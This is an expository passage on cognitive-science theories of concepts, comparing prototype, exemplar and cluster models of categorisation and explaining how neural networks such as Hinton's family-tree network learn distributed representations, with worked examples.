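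The formula makes borderline cases unsurprising. A thing that flies and scores exactly 9 is a bird for someone with the weights in the table, but not for someone who gives flying a weight of 2. The same person might also change the weights between sessions, and then the concept would not be fully stable. But a slight change in the threshold would have the same effect on the person's judgement, even if the properties and their weights stayed the same, so McCloskey and Glucksberg's results do not settle whether the stability claim is true.

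If one score determines both typicality and membership, more typical items should be more likely to count as members. Hampton's reanalysis largely supports this. The correlation between an item's average typicality and the proportion of people who accepted it as a member was 0.89. Obvious members and obvious non-members would produce a high correlation on almost any theory, so he also tested the 324 borderline items separately. For these items, the correlation was still 0.85 after he adjusted for differences between categories.

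### Car seats, chairs and furniture

In logic, class inclusion is *transitive*, so if all car seats are chairs and all chairs are furniture, then all car seats are furniture. This fits the classical view, in which definitions are nested inside one another. But similarity is not transitive, because one thing can resemble a second, and the second a third, even though the first hardly resembles the third.

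Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for such cases. Twenty students judged whether objects belonged to narrower categories such as chairs and lamps, and whether the objects and the narrower categories were furniture. Many accepted that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. Among the cases in which a student had accepted the narrower category as furniture, 22% followed this pattern. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight broad categories, the figure was 21.2%. The percentages are a poor guide to how common the pattern is in everyday life, because Hampton chose the objects to produce it.

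Some of the answers may only reflect ambiguous words. A rocky ledge is perhaps a shelf in a different sense from a living-room shelf. If ambiguity explained everything, students who did not give the intransitive pattern should have kept to one sense and denied that the ledge was a shelf. Hampton checked 44 objects on which the students were divided. Among the answers that did not fit the intransitive pattern, about as many placed the object in both categories as in neither, so ambiguity could explain at most about half of the items.

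Hampton's explanation is that the two judgements rely on different properties. Chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and are found in homes, whereas car seats resemble chairs because they have a back and are for sitting on. On this account, the students did not contradict themselves, because they took "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. Hampton expected that most would have said no if he had asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. The experiments therefore do not challenge the logic of class inclusion, but they count against the idea that people answer such questions by checking whether one definition contains the other.

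### Are prototypes made of properties?

If BIRD works like the prototype above, the definition claim is false of it, but the decomposition claim still holds, since the prototype is a bundle of properties. But the experiments do not independently support decomposition, because the task required people to answer with lists of properties. Rosch and Mervis conceded that separate properties of this kind "may be an analytic myth", since a property's context can affect how people perceive and understand it. The formula also goes further than Rosch, who wrote that her principles were about how categories form in a culture and were not meant as a model of how adult speakers process them.

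Some prototypes do not seem to have a list of properties. Rosch had earlier worked with the Dani of New Guinea, whose language had only two colour words, and found that they learned colour categories centred on a clear red or blue more easily than categories centred on an intermediate hue. A good red is a point in a range of hues, and other reds lie nearer to it or further away. In his 1997 chapter, Hampton distinguishes prototypes that are lists of properties from prototypes that are central points in a space of similarities.

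The categories that Rosch and Mervis studied can be described either by a list of properties or by a central point in a space. In related work, 15 people per category rated how similar every pair of items was, and a statistical procedure placed the items in a space so that similar ones lay close together. The items that shared the most properties with the rest of their category lay nearest the centre. We therefore cannot tell from evidence of typicality alone whether people store the list or the point.

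### Typical odd numbers

An odd number is a whole number not divisible by two, and 7 is no more odd than 831. If typicality effects showed that a concept has a prototype instead of a definition, ODD NUMBER should not produce them. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this by repeating Rosch's experiments with four categories that seem to have definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures) alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables.

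People rated some members of all eight categories as better examples than others, and they verified the better examples faster in both kinds of category. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. The participants judged that it was not a matter of degree for odd numbers and the other defined categories, but they then rated some members of those categories as better examples than others.

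These results show that we cannot infer from typicality ratings or verification times alone that a concept lacks a definition. The ratings must measure something other than degree of membership, at least for odd numbers. The results do not show that FRUIT has a definition, because different causes can produce similar ratings. Barsalou found that for natural categories the best predictor of an item's typicality was how representative it was of the category, but that other factors, such as how often people encounter the item, also mattered. Hampton suggests that, since all odd numbers fit the rule equally well, only the other factors can affect their typicality, and that people rate 3 and 7 as more typical than 831 because they use them more.

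Evidence about membership is a stronger argument against definitions than evidence about typicality. Anyone who knows the rule can tell whether 831 is odd by looking at its last digit, but no comparable check settles whether bookends are furniture. The case against definitions should therefore rest on the disagreements that McCloskey and Glucksberg found and on the long failure to find definitions, and much less on the fact that people judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins.

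### A definition behind the prototype

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their results fit a dual theory, similar to Smith and Medin's, that distinguishes a concept's core from its identification procedure. In the version that Hampton calls the "binary view", the defining core settles membership, and people use a prototype for quick identification and for judging typicality. The core of GRANDMOTHER, for example, is being the mother of a parent, while the prototype has white hair and bakes cookies. A woman of forty with dark hair may be an untypical grandmother, but she is fully a grandmother if her daughter has a child. The prototype is useful because strangers can see a woman's hair without knowing her family tree.

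Hampton's 1998 reanalysis contains some evidence for this separation. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Perhaps they judged typicality by appearance and membership by something deeper. But only 36 of the 482 items departed this far from the prediction, and many of these have other explanations. People tend to give unfamiliar things such as lampreys low typicality ratings, and orange juice may have seemed typical of fruit only because people associate the two. Hampton notes that even the results for whales do not require a separate core, since people may use the same properties for both judgements but give appearance less weight when judging membership.

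The main difficulty for the binary view is finding the cores. Its defenders have definitions for kinship terms and mathematical concepts, but few for concepts like FURNITURE. If FURNITURE has a core that settles membership, it is puzzling that people change their minds about whether bookends are furniture. Defenders can say that people use the prototype to answer such questions, but then the core again plays no part in sorting. Armstrong and colleagues did not think adding a core would be enough, and argued that theories based on features are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

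Prototype theorists can accept that some concepts have definitions. Hampton places PRIME NUMBER and RECTANGLE outside the scope of the theory and doubts that anyone would want to explain GRANDMOTHER by a prototype alone. But he reports a complication that the linguist George Lakoff raised. The definition of GRANDMOTHER relies on MOTHER, and a mother normally provides the egg, gives birth and raises the child. When different women do these things, which of them is the mother may be a matter of degree, and the definition of GRANDMOTHER would then be no more precise than the concept MOTHER.

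## Do people store a summary or the examples?

Prototype theorists gave up definitions but kept the classical assumption that a person stores one summary of each category. Exemplar theorists dropped that assumption too. An *exemplar* is a memory of an individual instance, such as a particular robin. On this theory, someone judges that an animal is a bird because it resembles the birds they remember more than it resembles the other animals they remember.

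### What an average leaves out

People judge wooden spoons to be fairly large for spoons, although neither spoons nor wooden things are generally large. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho mention this in *Categorization and Concepts* as a puzzle about combining concepts, but it also illustrates a weakness of simple prototypes. A prototype of SPOON that lists a typical size and a typical material separately does not record that wooden spoons tend to be larger. Someone who remembers particular spoons can recall the wooden ones and notice that they are big.

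An average also loses information about how much the cases vary. Suppose the caps of one mushroom species are all between 4 and 6 centimetres wide, while those of another range from 1 to 9, and both average 5. A 9-centimetre cap is equally far from both averages, although only the second species has caps that wide. A prototype theorist can add ranges and correlations to the summary, but the more detail the summary includes, the less it differs from a record of the instances.

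Exemplar theory must also explain some findings that seem to require a prototype. In a common experiment, people learn to sort patterns that are all variations on a prototype they are not shown during training. When they later see the prototype, they classify it almost as quickly and accurately as the training patterns. After several days, they have also forgotten more about the training patterns than about the prototype. Nosofsky and Johansen explain the first result without a stored summary. The prototype closely resembles many of the training patterns, whereas any one training pattern may closely resemble only itself. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* extends the idea to typicality, treating it as a thing's total similarity to the stored exemplars. A robin would then be a typical bird because it resembles so many remembered birds.

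The forgetting has a similar explanation. A training pattern matches its own memory exactly, but this advantage shrinks as memories become easier to confuse. The prototype doesn't lose this advantage because it had no memory of its own. The typicality results are therefore compatible with both theories, and deciding between them requires categories for which their predictions differ.

### Five items against four

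Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, constructed such categories. In their theory, the similarity between two items is a product with one factor for each property. The factor is 1 if the items match and a number *s* between 0 and 1 if they don't. If *s* is 0.2 for every property, items that differ in one property have a similarity of 0.2, and items that differ in two have a similarity of 0.04. The probability that a person puts item x in category A is

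*P(A | x) = (summed similarity of x to the stored As) / (summed similarity of x to all stored items)*

Because the factors multiply, one very similar memory counts for more than several moderately similar ones. A single difference can outweigh any number of matches. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but isn't taken for one. If the factor for a mismatch on being alive is close to zero, the whole product is too. Being alive then works much like a necessary condition, although the theory contains no definitions. The additive prototype formula has more trouble with mannequins, because their many matches still raise the total similarity.

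Category A had five members and category B had four. Each item had four properties with two possible values, coded as 1 and 0. In one experiment, the items were cards with geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number. In another, they were schematic faces that varied in the height and separation of the eyes, the length of the nose and the height of the mouth. The prototype of A is 1111 and that of B is 0000, though half of the Bs have a 1 on the second property. In the table, an item's "neighbour" is one that differs from it in only one property.

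| Item | Code | Matches with own prototype | Neighbours in own category | Neighbours in other category | Mean errors in learning (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1110 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| A2 | 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| A3 | 1011 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| A4 | 1101 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11.9 |
| A5 | 0111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8.2 |
| B1 | 1100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 15.2 |
| B2 | 0110 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12.9 |
| B3 | 0001 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6.6 |
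| B4 | 0000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |

The important comparison is between A1 and A2, which differ only in the second property. A1 has the value typical of its category and A2 does not, so prototype theory predicts that A1 should be at least as easy to learn as A2, however a person weights the properties. Exemplar theory generally predicts the opposite, because A1 has two neighbours in the wrong category and A2 has none. With *s* set to 0.2 for every property, the formula gives a 92% chance of classifying A2 correctly and a 76% chance for A1.

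Thirty-two people learned the geometric figures by guessing and being told the answer. They averaged 4.9 errors on A1 and 3.3 on A2, and exemplar theory predicts fewer errors on A2. Another 32 people, who learned the faces, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which was statistically reliable only among the 14 who mastered the task. All 14 later classified A2 faster than A1.

However, neither experiment found a significant difference between the two items in the tests without feedback that followed learning. The prototype model, which was adjusted to allow for memory of the training items, also predicted the order of the test results nearly as well as the exemplar model. For the geometric figures, the correlation between predicted and observed order was 0.79 for the prototype model and 0.81 for the exemplar model. For errors during learning, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.99.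 The experiments thus favour exemplar theory, but most of the evidence comes from the learning phase.

### The generalized context model

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's theory to properties that vary continuously, such as size. His *generalized context model* represents each remembered instance as a point in a space with one dimension for each property. In a common version, the distance between items x and y is

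*d(x, y) = c × (w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|)*

Each weight w is the share of attention that a dimension receives, and the weights add up to 1. The number c measures how sharply the person distinguishes the items. Other versions use the straight-line distance defined earlier. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

*s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y))*

Similarity falls exponentially with distance. It is 1 for identical items, about 0.37 at a distance of 1, and about 0.05 at a distance of 3. The probability of choosing a category is again that category's share of the summed similarity. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule follows from the exponential, because each increase in distance multiplies similarity by a fraction.

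Suppose someone remembers two mushrooms of kind A and two of kind B. One A had a cap 1 centimetre wide on a 1-centimetre stem, and the other had a cap 9 centimetres wide on a 9-centimetre stem. The Bs had caps 6 and 8 centimetres wide, both on 5-centimetre stems. The person then finds a mushroom with a 9-centimetre cap and an 8-centimetre stem. If both dimensions get equal attention and c is 2, the distance between two mushrooms is the difference in cap width plus the difference in stem height.

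| Compared with | Cap, stem (cm) | Distance from the new mushroom | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 1, 1 | 15 | below 0.0001 |
| Large A | 9, 9 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| Narrower B | 6, 5 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Wider B | 8, 5 | 4 | 0.0183 |
| Average of the As | 5, 5 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| Average of the Bs | 7, 5 | 5 | 0.0067 |

An exemplar model compares the new mushroom with the four remembered ones. The summed similarity is 0.368 for A and 0.021 for B, so the probability of answering A is about 95%. A prototype model that uses the same formula but compares the mushroom only with the two averages gives A a probability of about 12%. Shifting attention between cap width and stem height never makes A the more likely answer, because the two averages have the same stem height and B's is closer in cap width. The prototype model goes wrong because A's average, a medium-sized mushroom that the person has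 never seen, does not record that wide caps go with tall stems.

### Prototypes early, exemplars late

By the 1990s, exemplar models were outperforming prototype models in this kind of experiment. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that the experiments favoured exemplar models. Researchers typically used about four items per category, few enough to memorise, and categories that were hard to tell apart. Researchers also tended to fit their models to performance at the end of training, when people had seen the same few items many times.

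Smith and Minda instead had students learn two categories of seven made-up words, based on prototypes such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", and fitted both models to each student's answers at successive stages. In the first experiment, which lasted 392 trials, the prototype model fitted better early on, but the two models fitted about equally well at the end. Smith and Minda also simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes. The prototype model fitted the simulated answers better than the other model did, by about the same margin as it had for the students' early answers.

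In a second experiment with 560 trials, the exemplar model was clearly better by the end. This time the prototype model had an early advantage only for categories that included an exception, a word that looked more like the other category's prototype. The results suggest that people often begin with a rough summary and come to rely on particular items as they get to know them. With smaller and less distinct categories, though, the exemplar model was better even early in learning. Size and distinctness varied together, so we can't tell which one matters.

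Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that the results also depend on how people turn similarity into an answer. In the basic exemplar model, if category A has 80% of the summed similarity, a person answers A 80% of the time. A more decisive person with the same memories might answer A almost every time. Once Nosofsky and Zaki allowed for this, the exemplar model could account for Smith and Minda's results, and it predicted answers to new items better than the prototype model. This weakens the case for early prototypes considerably, because a prototype model can fit better even if people haven't stored a prototype.

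The two sides also disagreed about Medin and Schaffer's categories, which other researchers had used many times. Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 sets of results in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). They concluded that exemplar models fitted the results better only because they reproduced people's better performance on training items, and that other models fitted equally well when given the same ability. Nosofsky replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* (2000) that many of the 30 experiments were unsuitable for comparing the theories, often because they had not really tested the original categories.

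### Storing a few clusters

The person with the mushrooms could also store one summary of small As and another of large ones. In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms tested this kind of compromise on the same 30 sets of results. Their models divide each category into groups and store the average of each group. A model with one group per category is a prototype model, and one in which every item is its own group is an exemplar model. There are 52 ways to divide the five As and 15 to divide the four Bs, which makes 780 models.

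The exemplar model had the best average rank, but it was the best model for only two of the 30 sets. The prototype model was never the best. But when people had to answer under time pressure, the prototype model ranked second on average and the exemplar model 81st. That finding comes from only three sets of results, but it suggests that people can use different information for the same categories depending on the circumstances.

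A model of this kind still needs an account of how learners form the groups. Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis provided one in 2004 with SUSTAIN, which starts simple and adds a cluster only after a surprise. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe a surprise as either a wrong prediction or an item too unlike any existing cluster. To classify an item, SUSTAIN uses only the cluster that responds most strongly. Such a learner would need one cluster for A mushrooms if it had met only small ones, and would add another on meeting a large one. A uniform category may end up with something like a prototype, while an irregular one needs more clusters and a very unusual item may get its own.

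### Exemplars in a neural network

The generalized context model describes how people classify things after they have learned the categories, but researchers have to estimate its attention weights by fitting them to people's answers. John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992), a neural network, learns these weights. It has an input unit for each dimension, a hidden unit for each exemplar and an output unit for each category. A hidden unit is most active when the input matches its exemplar, and its activity falls exponentially with distance, as in Nosofsky's formula. The connections from hidden units to output units record how strongly each exemplar counts for or against each category.

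After each answer, ALCOVE compares its output with the correct category. To reduce the error, it slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to the output units and the attention given to each dimension. If cap width distinguishes two kinds of mushroom and colour doesn't, attention shifts towards width. Differences in width then count for more, and mushrooms that differ only in colour become more similar in the model.

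ALCOVE is a neural network in which each hidden unit stands for a particular point in the space of properties, so the unit's role is easy to state. Other networks, including some that store a prototype and individual instances in the same connections, spread the information over many units.

### Is a set of memories a concept?

Goldstone and colleagues describe an extreme version of exemplar theory in which a person's representation of a concept consists only of the examples they have encountered. One might object that this theory explains how people manage without concepts, since memories of robins, ducks and a neighbour's parrot don't seem to be a thought about birds in general.

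In Medin and Schaffer's theory, each remembered example includes its category, so a new animal can remind someone that similar animals were birds. Medin and Schaffer allow that people may also have general information about a category, and claim only that people don't use it to classify things. Hintzman takes the exemplar approach further. In his theory, people store only individual experiences and work out general knowledge when they need it. A question about birds activates many memories at once, and what they have in common stands out. If this is right, someone can think that birds have beaks without having stored that fact or a prototype of a bird.

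The theory is less convincing for concepts that people learn from descriptions or define by rules. Someone can learn what a dodo is from a book, and a person who has seen thousands of odd numbers still has a rule that covers the next one. Hintzman limits the theory to learning by example for now, but assumes that what people learn through language enters the same memory store. That assumption makes the theory more general but also makes "exemplar" a much looser term, because a remembered sentence about all dodos is not an instance of a dodo.

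Exemplar theory rejects the definition claim but can accept decomposition. Medin and Schaffer's exemplars are lists of properties, though no list describes the whole category. The theory is harder to reconcile with the stability claim, at least in its strict form, because each new bird adds to the stored set and the thing being classified affects which memories a person retrieves. A person may classify a sparrow and an ostrich as birds by retrieving entirely different memories.

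### Beyond summaries and whole examples

Some recent models make the choice between prototypes and exemplars less stark. *Cobweb* (2024) describes a model that can learn in either way. It sorts its experiences into a single tree, with individual cases at the ends of the branches and increasingly general summaries closer to the root.

Bennett and Gobet also object that most models are given the properties in advance. Nosofsky and colleagues, for example, extended exemplar theory to how people classify rocks, but relied on people's ratings of features such as shininess and roughness, or of how similar the rocks were. This doesn't explain how people came to see the rocks that way. Results from simple artificial categories also may not apply to natural ones. Bennett and Gobet cite a 2020 study by Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths, who collected over 500,000 human classifications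 of 10,000 photographs and did not find the usual advantage for exemplar models.

Bennett and Gobet's own model, CogAct, learns by *chunking*, which means joining elements into a larger unit that memory can treat as one. A chess player, for example, may come to see several pieces as a single familiar formation. CogAct learns simple logical rules, artificial categories, and categories from literature, chess and music, all without changes to its design. For music, it works directly from the notes in the score. Bennett and Gobet also use it to simulate individual listeners, since one person may hear an unfamiliar piece as Mozart and another as Beethoven. A chunk may be a short pattern that occurs in several pieces; it need not be a whole remembered piece or an average of everything by one composer. The learner has to discover such patterns, whereas Medin and Schaffer chose the four properties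 of their figures in advance.

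## How does a neural network represent a concept?

The models of categorisation described so far mostly start from properties that a researcher has chosen. Anyone building a neural network has to decide what its units stand for, and *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) links two extreme choices to two theories of meaning. On the *structuralist* approach, a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts and has no internal structure. The natural design has one unit for each concept and represents the relations as connections between units. On the *componential* approach, a concept is a set of features. The natural design has one unit for each feature, so a concept is a pattern of activity over many units. This design adopts the decomposition claim but not the definition claim.

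Representing concepts as patterns of features explains why some concepts are similar, and it lets a network recover a whole concept from some of its features. But a set of features alone provides no obvious way to distinguish "John hit Mary" from "Mary hit John", which involve the same concepts in different roles. If each concept has its own unit instead, connections between units can code these relations, but the unit for GORILLA is no more similar to the unit for CHIMPANZEE than to the unit for ONION.

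### Bleggs and rubes

In *Neural Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compares two small networks that sort imaginary objects. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium. Both networks have a unit for each of the five properties, with an activity of +1 for the blegg's version and −1 for the rube's.

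The pairwise network has ten connections, one between each pair of property units. A connection's weight grows when its two units are often active together, a principle called Hebb's rule. Suppose that all the weights have reached 1, and that a new object is furred (+1), egg-shaped (+1) and reddish purple (−0.67). Nobody has checked whether it glows or what it contains. The units for glowing and for containing vanadium each receive 1 + 1 − 0.67 = 1.33, so the network predicts that the object has both properties. The network has no unit for BLEGG and represents the concept as a pattern of activity in which it tends to settle.

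The hub network adds a central unit for BLEGG and connects each property unit only to that. With the same weights, the central unit receives an input of 1.33 and then activates the units for glowing and vanadium. This takes two steps, whereas the pairwise network may take a long time to settle. The pairwise network can also count evidence twice, because activating the glowing unit strengthens the vanadium unit, which in turn strengthens the glowing unit. The hub network is also much easier to extend, since 100 properties require only 100 connections, compared with 4,950 in the pairwise network.

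The hub network's disadvantage is that every inference goes through the category. Suppose red objects never glow, even if they are furred and otherwise like bleggs. The pairwise network can represent this with a strong direct connection between colour and glowing, but in the hub network colour affects glowing only through BLEGG. If a certain shade of blue and a certain round shape each suggest vanadium but together always mean palladium, both networks need an extra unit for the combination.

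Yudkowsky's follow-up, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, notes that someone who has observed all of an object's properties may still want to argue about whether it is really a blegg. A possible reason is that the hub network's central unit can remain undetermined after every property unit has a value. The pairwise network has no central unit, so no question would remain once the properties were known. Perhaps some arguments about whether bookends are furniture also continue after all the properties are known.

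### Chimpanzees and onions

A *distributed representation* is a coding scheme in which many units represent each concept and each unit helps to represent many concepts. Its main attraction is that it generalises without a separate mechanism for doing so. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and becomes more inclined to think that gorillas do too.

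Suppose that ten active units represent chimpanzees, and that seven of them are also active for every other ape. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network adds 0.1 to the weight of the connection from each of the ten to a unit for liking onions. That unit now receives an extra 1.0 when the network represents chimpanzees and an extra 0.7 when it represents gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the seven shared connections. The unit for liking onions is then activated mainly by the three units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. If each concept had a single unit of its own, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections would not affect gorillas.

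A network with one unit per concept can also generalise if activity spreads from each unit to those for similar concepts, but then many units are active for each concept, as in a network that uses patterns. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart concede that it is hard to draw a clean line between the two designs. They also describe each active unit as coding a *microfeature* of the thing represented, which may be finer than any property we have a word for. Patterns help a network generalise only if similar concepts have similar patterns, and in most earlier demonstrations the researcher had chosen the patterns. Hinton's own network was meant to learn them.

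### Two families with the same tree

The network learned about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The two family trees have the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the other family. Colin's counterpart is Alfonso. Each fact has the form person, relationship, person, as in "Colin has-father James", and there are 12 relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece. The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third. There are 104 of these questions, and eight have two answers, because Colin, Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts. *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026), which still uses the families as test material, counts each answer as a separate fact, for a total of 112.

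| Layer | Units | What the units code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 and 12 | One unit for each person and one for each relationship |
| Second | 6 and 6 | A learned code for the person and another for the relationship |
| Third | 12 | Combinations of the two codes |
| Fourth | 6 | A learned code for the answer |
| Output | 24 | One unit for each person |

For a question about Colin's aunts, the input units for Colin and has-aunt are on and the rest are off. The input vectors for any two people therefore differ in exactly two entries, so the distance between them is always √2, about 1.41. Nothing in the input makes Colin more like his sister than like an Italian grandmother. Hinton compares this with words, since words with similar meanings don't usually have similar forms.

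The information about each person then has to pass through only six units. Even if these units could only be on or off, they would have 64 possible patterns, more than enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code, so the bottleneck alone doesn't force the network to group people sensibly. But with arbitrary codes, the later layers would have to learn nearly every fact separately. Codes that reflect the structure of the families make the answers easier to compute.

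### Training by back-propagation

In Hinton's network, a unit's activity y rises smoothly with its total weighted input x instead of jumping at a threshold:

*y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, and large positive and negative totals give activities close to 1 and 0. Because the curve is smooth, it is possible to calculate how a tiny change in any weight would affect the network's error, which is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe a procedure that does this in two passes. The forward pass works out the activities, layer by layer, from input to output. The backward pass starts at the output units, where each unit with activity y and desired activity d gets an error signal:

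*δ = (y − d) × y × (1 − y)*

Each weight leading into the unit then changes in proportion to −δ times the activity of the sending unit. Suppose the output unit for Maria has an activity of 0.6 when it should be 0. Its error signal, δ, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the sending unit has an activity of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.0072.

A hidden unit has no target activity, so the procedure calculates its error signal from those of the units it feeds into. It multiplies each of their signals by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by y × (1 − y), where y is the hidden unit's activity. It repeats this for each earlier layer, so a wrong answer about Colin's aunts changes the six-unit code for Colin.

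Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions. He adjusted the weights after each sweep through all 100, for 1,500 sweeps. After each adjustment, he also shrank every weight by 0.2%, so that only weights that helped to reduce the error stayed large. The shrinking made the result easier to interpret. Without it, the network learned the facts in only 573 sweeps.

By the end of training, the network answered all the training questions correctly. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights, and it answered all four of the remaining questions correctly the first time and three of the four the second time. Eight answers are not many, and the identical structure of the family trees made the questions easier. But chance is a poor explanation when there are 24 people to choose from. Simple association is also a poor explanation, because the person in each test question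 had never appeared with the correct answer in training and had often appeared with other people. A network that relied on direct correlations would have tended to choose one of those other people.

### What the hidden units coded

Hinton examined the weights from the 24 input units to the six units that code the person, and found a clear interpretation for three of the six. One mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another coded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded which branch of the family a person belonged to. None of the inputs specified nationality, generation or branch. Since most of the other units did not code nationality, Colin and Alfonso had very similar codes, and much of what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

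Suppose that "Victoria has-father Christopher" is one of the omitted facts. Victoria is English, of the middle generation and in the same branch as her brother Arthur. Her father must be a man one generation up, and Christopher is the only English man of the oldest generation in that branch. The network can learn each part of this from other facts, such as that Christopher is Arthur's father and that Roberto is the father of Lucia, Victoria's Italian counterpart. Hinton calls a step like "middle generation and one generation up, so oldest generation" a *micro-inference*. It uses some features of the question to predict some features of the answer, and it applies to many people.

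None of the six units coded the person's sex, which is surprising in a network that learned about husbands and sisters. According to Hinton, this is because each of the 12 relationships already fixes the sex of the answer. One of the six units for relationships did code the sex of the answer. If the questions had included "spouse", coding the sex of the person asked about would also have been useful.

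The network therefore learns features that help it answer a particular set of questions, and these features need not define anyone. Christopher and his wife Penelope have the same nationality, generation and branch, and the same son and daughter. The only other questions about them ask for Christopher's wife and Penelope's husband, and the relationship in the question determines the answer. A network could give the couple identical codes in the second layer and still answer every question, but it would have to distinguish them in the fourth layer, which codes answers. The same person thus has different features when the question is about them and when they are the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the stability claim. Hinton considers this a possible objection, and replies that a network could also have one standard code for each concept and a way of translating between the standard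 code and the codes for different roles.

The network supports the decomposition claim in a way that Rosch and Mervis's lists of properties could not, because it received only names and relationships, yet some of its units came to code properties that people recognise. But the regularity of two identical family trees made this a favourable case, and the experimenter had to interpret the units. Hinton prefers to describe a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, which avoids asking whether the network really understands what "old" means but also leaves open whether the unit represents a property in the philosopher's sense. Nor does training guarantee that single units will have a clear meaning. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), one of the main lessons of 1980s research is that networks trained in this way tend to develop shared and overlapping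 codes.

### Must the two theories be rivals?

Hinton later used the family trees to argue that the structuralist and componential theories are compatible. In the lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky say both sides of the old debate are wrong, because a network can use vectors of features to implement a graph of relations. The facts about who is related to whom make up such a graph. The network stores it without giving each person a separate unit in its hidden layers, and answers in one forward pass, without an explicit rule such as "a mother's husband is a father".

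The slides also explain why the obvious alternative, a unit for each concept and a connection for each relation, does not work. A connection has a weight but no label, so it cannot show whether it stands for "father of" or "aunt of". It also joins only two units, whereas "A is between B and C" relates three things.

In 2025, Hinton made the same argument in a public lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The abstract describes the family-tree network as a tiny language model from 1985 that unified two theories of meaning, and today's large language models as descendants of that network.

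The network shows that one system can have both features and relational knowledge, but it is less clear that this settles what makes a concept the concept it is. The features developed only because they helped to predict relations, so a structuralist could say that the relations come first and the features are just an efficient way of storing them. A componential theorist could reply that the network uses the features to produce answers to new questions. The relational knowledge is also limited. Given "Colin" and "father", the network can produce "James", but it cannot take "father" and "James" and work out whose father James is. The question has to be put in terms of James's son or daughter instead. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, but chose the simpler design because a larger one would have learned more slowly.

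### Dogs in general and Rover in particular

The family trees contain only individual people, so the network doesn't show how to represent a category such as DOG alongside its members. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) had already proposed a way to do that in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*. In their model, each experience produces a pattern of activity and slightly changes the weights between the units. The memory keeps no copy of the pattern. The changes from different experiences add up in the same weights, and part of a pattern can later bring back the rest.

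In a small invented example, two units code a name and four code how a dog looks, with +1 for having a property and −1 for lacking it. A child sees three dogs in the park, each of which somebody calls "dog", and a neighbour's dog called Rover.

| Dog | Name units | Floppy ears | Long tail | Short hair | Brown coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog in the park | +1, +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second dog in the park | +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
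| Third dog in the park | +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rover | +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

All weights start at 0. For simplicity, each experience adds the product of two units' activities to the weight between them. The weight between the first name unit and the unit for floppy ears is therefore −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The other weights are calculated in the same way.

| | Floppy ears | Long tail | Short hair | Brown coat |
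|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the first name unit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights from the second name unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Input when the child hears "dog" (+1, +1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Input when the child hears "Rover" (+1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The word "dog" brings back a brown, short-haired dog with floppy ears and a long tail. This is a prototype, since no dog the child has met has all four properties. The unusual properties of the three dogs in the park have been outweighed by more common ones, so the word "dog" no longer brings any of them back. The word "Rover" still brings back Rover, whose coat isn't brown. The network can also go from a dog's appearance to its name. Rover's appearance gives the name units inputs of 4 and −4, which is the pattern for "Rover", while the prototype's appearance gives them 8 and 4, the pattern for "dog".

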